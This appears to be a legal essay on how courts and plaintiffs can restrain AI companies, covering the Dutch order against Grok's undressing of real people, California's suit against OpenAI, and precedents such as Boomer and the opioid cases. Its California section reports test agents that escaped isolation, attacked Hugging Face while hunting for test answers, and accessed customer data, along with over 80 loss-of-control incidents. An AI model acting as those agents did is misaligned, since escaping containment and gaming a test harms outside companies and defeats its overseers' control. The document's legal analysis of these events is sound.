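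In January xAI limited image generation to paying users and added filters, but Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, found that Grok would still undress people in images. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) came on March 26, five weeks after Offlimits applied for a hearing, whereas Shaun Thompson's case against the London police took 23 months.

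The judge gave four orders:

- xAI may not generate or distribute sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent.
- It may not produce or distribute in the Netherlands anything that counts as child pornography under Dutch law.
- The two companies that run X may not offer Grok there while xAI is breaking these bans. (For the American one, only the ban on undressing people counts.)
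- All three companies must confirm in writing to Offlimits how they have complied.

A company that disobeys must pay €100,000 a day, up to a maximum of €10 million each.

For pictures of real people, the judge relied on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. A photograph of someone is personal data, and turning it into a fake nude without consent is an unlawful use of that data. This reasoning doesn't apply to images of children who don't exist, so for those the judge used a general provision of the Dutch Civil Code on wrongful acts, which covers conduct that breaks society's unwritten standards.

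xAI and X made the case easier to decide by agreeing that nobody should be able to make such images. They said their safeguards already prevented it, and their lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject" any suggestion to the contrary. But on March 9, Offlimits had Grok turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing, and Grok never checked whether he had agreed. The companies also argued that no safeguard could work every time, which the judge found hard to square with their claim that the images were now impossible. They had not tested requests that mentioned a child's age, because such requests are forbidden.

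The judge therefore found reasonable doubt about the safeguards and held that the companies had not dispelled it. That standard is generous to plaintiffs. The people who sued over the Large Hadron Collider also raised doubts about a safety claim, but their lawsuits failed. Grok, however, had already produced millions of the images, so the only doubt was whether it had stopped producing them.

xAI argued that users make the images and only use Grok as a tool. The judge answered that xAI controls what Grok can do, which makes it the right company to prevent unlawful images whether or not it is also liable for them. A court could say the same of any AI system that a company runs on its own servers, including the medical adviser.

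### Enforcement without a government

Dutch law lets a foundation sue to protect other people's interests if it meets certain conditions. In a public-interest case like this one, Offlimits did not have to name its supporters or show how many it had. An American group that sued over a danger to the public would have to find a member with a concrete injury.

The companies would pay any penalty to Offlimits, not to the state. Offlimits thus has a financial reason to keep testing Grok, and no minister can decide to leave the order unenforced, as President Trump did with the TikTok law. The order is weaker because the penalties are capped. Each company reaches its cap after 100 days, and the three together could owe at most €30 million, while investors valued xAI at more than $200 billion in early 2026. Offlimits could ask a judge for higher penalties if the first ones failed. It could collect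 most easily from X's Irish company, since courts in the EU generally enforce each other's judgments, whereas an American court might refuse to enforce a Dutch penalty.

The order's reach is disputable. It protects people who live in the Netherlands, but Offlimits (2026) maintains that xAI must remove the function everywhere, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a picture lives. That seems right in practice, unless xAI finds a way to recognize Dutch residents. The written confirmation goes only to Offlimits, so outsiders can't easily tell how well the companies have complied.

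People could still use Grok to answer questions, write code and make other kinds of pictures. The judge never had to weigh benefits against harms, because nobody defended the function as useful. The order also had political support. On the same day, the European Parliament backed a ban on apps that create such images, the Cyprus Mail reported.

The medical adviser would be much harder to restrain this way. xAI can block all edits to pictures of real people and lose little. But if a judge ordered the adviser's maker to guarantee that it would never recommend a wrong dose, the company could comply only by ending advice about doses, which helps save lives. An order could work if it covered a function that can be removed without disabling the rest. For example, a judge might forbid the adviser to prescribe for infants if tests showed that it did this badly.

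Regulators took longer. The European Commission opened its own investigation of X and Grok in January 2026 and had not finished it by December, when the EU's ban on these tools took effect. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) points out that X never assessed Grok in its three annual risk reports, although European law requires very large platforms to look for such risks. In one report, X rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. Vergnolle thinks a new ban is of limited use if officials don't enforce the rules they already have.

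Others have copied the Dutch approach. The British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok after it produced sexualized images of her (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). American courts may be less receptive. In October 2026, an appeals court blocked Minnesota's ban on the same kind of tool, after a lower court had left the ban in force (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

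### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Hundreds of these agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

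Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI left out safeguards it uses in its public products, used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

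The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Both numbers are hard to interpret, because an agent that opened a forbidden web page and a swarm that broke into another company could each count as one incident. Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and the state alleges in its complaint that the company responded with blog posts and redacted messages. In a lawsuit, the state can ask a judge to compel fuller answers, which may be as valuable as any final order.

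The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, in violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, and that the company's testing is a public nuisance. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to end the unlawful practices, give up any profits from them, remove the danger, return money it obtained improperly, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation.

The penalty depends almost entirely on how the judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation, the two OpenAI entities would owe at most 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. If each customer who relied on a misleading promise counts as one, a million customers would bring the maximum to $5 billion.

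OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published since the attack and to stronger safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If rivals test their models in the same way, that could help OpenAI argue that it met the industry's standard of care, though the testing would be no safer for the companies that agents might attack next.

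This lawsuit avoids several obstacles that have stopped others. An attorney general who sues for the public under these statutes doesn't have to show a personal injury. The state also doesn't need to persuade a judge that an untested theory of disaster is plausible, since agents have already attacked somebody. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but the case could succeed even if the judge thought that fear was exaggerated. OpenAI would also find it hard to describe hacking as protected speech.

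California objects to how OpenAI develops and tests models, not to the popular ChatGPT product as people use it. The state's lawyers make a point of acknowledging that AI is useful in banking, medical diagnosis and drug research. They say it could also bring scientific breakthroughs, but only if companies develop it safely. This is partly a legal tactic, because courts consider social benefit in public nuisance cases.

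### How public nuisance works

The first public nuisances, in medieval England, were things like blocked highways and fouled rivers. California's Civil Code has defined the term since 1872, and a judge there would work through roughly these steps:

1. Did the defendant interfere with a right that the whole community shares, such as the right to clean air or safe streets? Smoke that spoils one neighbor's garden is a private nuisance.
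2. Was the interference substantial, so that an ordinary person would be seriously bothered by it?
3. Was it unreasonable? Judges mainly compare the gravity of the harm with the social usefulness of the defendant's conduct.
4. Did the defendant create the problem or help to create it?
5. If so, what would end it? The judge can order the defendant to stop, to change its methods, or to pay for removing the danger. Lawyers call this abatement.

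A defendant can raise the benefits of its conduct at the third step and often again at the fifth, where a judge considering an injunction looks at the hardship it would cause.

The result at the third step depends on how broadly the judge describes the conduct. If the conduct is "developing advanced AI," OpenAI can count new medicines as a benefit, but if it is "testing models that can hack without isolating them properly," the only benefit is the time and money the company saved. The second description, which is the state's, seems better because OpenAI could presumably have gotten nearly all the benefits of its research with a more secure test environment. Opponents of the medical adviser would likewise do better to describe the conduct narrowly. They would lose if they called the adviser itself a nuisance, since it saves about 5,000 lives a year, but they might win if they challenged only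 the practice of sending an update to every patient on the same morning, which saves hardly anyone.

The first step in California's argument is weaker. The agents attacked a private company, which could sue for its own losses, and a judge may doubt that this interferes with a public right. The state answers that any service connected to the internet could be next. It must also show that the danger persists, because a judge can't abate something that is over, but OpenAI says it has fixed its test environments. The 80 incidents may matter more than the attack on Hugging Face as evidence of a continuing danger.

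### The cement plant

*Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970) is the best-known American case on what to do when a harmful activity is worth far more than the damage it causes. It was a private nuisance case, but it raised the same problem of choosing a remedy. A cement plant near Albany, New York, covered its neighbors' land in dust and shook their houses with blasting. The company had invested more than $45 million in the plant and employed over 300 people. The trial court put the permanent damage to the neighbors' property at $185,000, about 0.4% of that investment.

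Until then, New York's courts had usually ordered such a defendant to stop. In 1913 they granted an injunction against a paper mill, which had cost more than $1 million, to protect a farmer who was losing about $100 a year. In *Boomer*, the state's top court abandoned that rule. It granted an injunction but said it would lift the order once the company paid the neighbors for all past and future damage. The company paid and kept the plant running.

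The judges also considered giving the company 18 months to find a way to control the dust, and closing the plant if it failed. They rejected this because better equipment would depend on research by the whole industry, which one plant could not speed up. They added that controlling air pollution was a job for governments, not for a lawsuit between neighbors. Judge Matthew Jasen, dissenting, would have set the deadline. He thought the majority was in effect selling the company a license to do wrong, and that the company would have no reason to pollute less once it had paid.

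A court that followed *Boomer* would let the medical adviser keep running and make the company that makes it pay for injuries. If wrong advice injured 2,000 patients a year, at an average of $500,000 each, the company would owe $1 billion a year. If each life saved is worth $10 million, the adviser's benefit is about $50 billion a year, so a ban would make little sense on these invented figures.

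The method doesn't work for the feared catastrophe. At the same $10 million per life, five million deaths would be a loss of $50 trillion, which no company could pay afterward. A judge could try to charge for the risk in advance, as the court in *Boomer* charged for future dust. The yearly charge would be $50 billion if the chance of catastrophe each year is one in a thousand and $500 million if it is one in 100,000, and nobody can show the judge which estimate is closer. Money also can't compensate the dead the way it can compensate homeowners for dust.

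Jasen's deadline would work better for AI than for cement, because the company that built an AI system largely controls whether an update can reach patients in stages or whether an agent can get out of a test environment. A judge could leave the current version in use and forbid the next one until the company had solved a specified problem.

### Lead paint and opioids

A product that a company sells to millions of people is unlike dust or a blocked road, and American courts disagree about whether public nuisance law covers such products. Two cases show the extremes.

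Ten California cities and counties sued the makers of lead paint, which can damage children's brains, in a case that Santa Clara County started in 2000. The courts found that the companies had promoted the paint for use inside homes decades earlier, when they already knew of the danger. In 2014 a trial judge ordered three of them to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing the paint. An appeals court upheld the finding of nuisance in 2017 but limited it to houses built before 1951, and in 2019 the companies settled for $305 million.

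Oklahoma sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioid painkillers. A trial judge found the company liable for public nuisance and ordered it to pay $465 million. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the ruling, five to one. It held that public nuisance law doesn't extend to making, marketing and selling a lawful product. The company had no control over the pills after selling them, and the majority thought that how to deal with the opioid epidemic was a policy matter for the legislature.

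The facts of these cases can be compared with the two AI cases.

| | Lead paint, California | Opioids, Oklahoma | OpenAI's tests | Medical adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the company still control the source of the danger? | No | No | Yes, in principle | Yes |
| Did people still want the product when the case was decided? | No, the US had banned it for homes in 1978 | Yes, for severe pain | The agents were not a product | Yes |
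| Result | Companies paid $305 million | State lost | Undecided | |

OpenAI ran the agents on its own systems, so the Oklahoma court's point about control counts against the company. It would also count against the adviser's maker, which keeps the adviser on its own servers and can change it overnight. But like opioids, the adviser is a lawful and valuable product, and a judge who reasoned as the Oklahoma court did would tell its opponents to go to the legislature. The California ruling is more favorable to plaintiffs, but it is less relevant than it looks because it made companies pay to clean up lead paint, which was no longer sold or wanted.

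Doctors still prescribe opioids even after drug makers, distributors and pharmacies agreed to pay more than $50 billion to settle lawsuits across the United States. Many of the settlements also required closer monitoring of suspicious orders.

### The states' suits over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks. The complaint has ten counts and names chief executive Sam Altman personally. The claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state seeks an injunction, damages and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

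Eight more states sued in October. According to Boone, they contend that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to kill themselves or hurt others, while pretending to be compassionate. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

These cases are closer to the medical adviser than California's case is, because they concern a product that hundreds of millions of people use and, in part, the quality of its medical advice. They are also more vulnerable to the Oklahoma court's objection. The deception claims avoid that objection, since a company has no right to mislead customers about a product, however useful it is. But because these claims depend on customers being misled, they would do little to restrain a company that was candid. If the adviser's maker told every patient about the risk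 of a faulty update and most of them used it anyway, a deception claim would fail and the risk would remain.

### Verdicts against social media companies

The states can point to recent success against another popular technology, social media. In March 2026, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had misled the public about children's safety on its apps, and set civil penalties of $375 million. The next day, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages.

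The lawyers attacked particular choices, such as endless feeds and what the companies told parents, and did not ask either jury to take away apps that most American teenagers used. This helped them get around a federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post. It also meant that jurors didn't have to decide whether social media does more harm than good.

The verdicts themselves awarded only money. New Mexico's $375 million is less than a day of Meta's revenue. The Los Angeles award was only $6 million, but many other young people have filed similar claims. If 2,000 of them each won as much, the total would be $12 billion, enough to make a company consider redesigning its feeds.

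Juries can't order a company to redesign its product. In a separate stage of the case, New Mexico brought its public nuisance claim to a judge and asked for changes to the apps, including effective age checks. A judge who orders such changes has a much harder task than a jury that sets a penalty, because somebody must then decide, perhaps for years, whether the age checks are good enough.

### Paying for the books

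A copyright lawsuit led to the largest payment by an AI company so far. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco, William Alsup, ruled that training a model on books was fair use, meaning it needed no permission, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, and the settlement got final approval in July 2026.

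Anthropic's settlement came to about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. The law allows up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, so a trial could in theory have cost the company $72 billion. The payment was less than 1% of the $183 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in the month it settled. The agreement required the company to destroy the pirated files, but not to withdraw or retrain Claude.

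A harsher remedy was available in principle, since US copyright law lets judges order the destruction of unlawful copies. In its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *New York Times* asked the court to order this for all unlawful copies of its work, including any models that contain its articles. That case was still pending in November 2026. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, has got companies to delete models. For example, in a 2021 settlement, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. But deleting a leading chatbot's model would disrupt the work of millions of people, whereas few would have missed Everalbum's algorithms.

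Payment works reasonably well in copyright because the main harm is financial. An author who receives $3,000 may think it too little, but the loss was mainly money and so is the compensation. AI companies probably also learned from the settlement to buy their books. The settlement is less encouraging as a model for safety, because it suggests that a company can break the law while it is small, grow quickly with the help of what it took, and settle later for a sum it can easily afford.

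### Elected plaintiffs

Bickel's objection to unelected judges hardly applies to *California v. OpenAI*. Californians elect their attorney general, and the trial judges of the San Francisco Superior Court face elections, though governors appoint many of them first. The judge would apply statutes that the legislature passed and can amend. Attorney General Bonta defended the lawsuit to the public in his weekly newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

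The pressure comes from both parties. Bonta is a Democrat, and in August 2026 Iowa's Republican attorney general led 15 states in demanding answers about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama's Republican attorney general issued a subpoena later that month. Because 86% of Americans favor independent safety standards for AI companies, these officials have reason to expect their voters' approval.

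Two objections remain: the legislature of 1872 had no view on AI agents, and a judge who uses its nuisance law to decide how OpenAI must test its models is making policy that elected lawmakers have not made. The Oklahoma court considered the second objection reason enough not to intervene. However, legislators wrote nuisance law broadly because they could not list every future danger, and they can still replace a judge's rules with their own.

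The other objection is that California's majority could end up deciding for people elsewhere. OpenAI has customers all over the world, and an order from San Francisco could delay a model wanted by people in Texas or Brazil, who can't vote for California's attorney general or judges. Congress could override state law, which would at least give the whole country a say.

A company is also less likely to evade a ruling when the plaintiff is an elected official, because the official who sought the ruling would also enforce it. But a successor friendlier to the company could settle the case on lenient terms or stop checking whether the company obeyed.

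Attorneys general choose their cases with voters in mind, and one who asked a judge to switch off the medical adviser would have to defend the request to patients who depend on it. Most would probably ask for staged updates, better warnings or money instead, so the adviser's popularity could rule out a ban before any judge saw the case. A private plaintiff such as Offlimits does not depend on voters' support.
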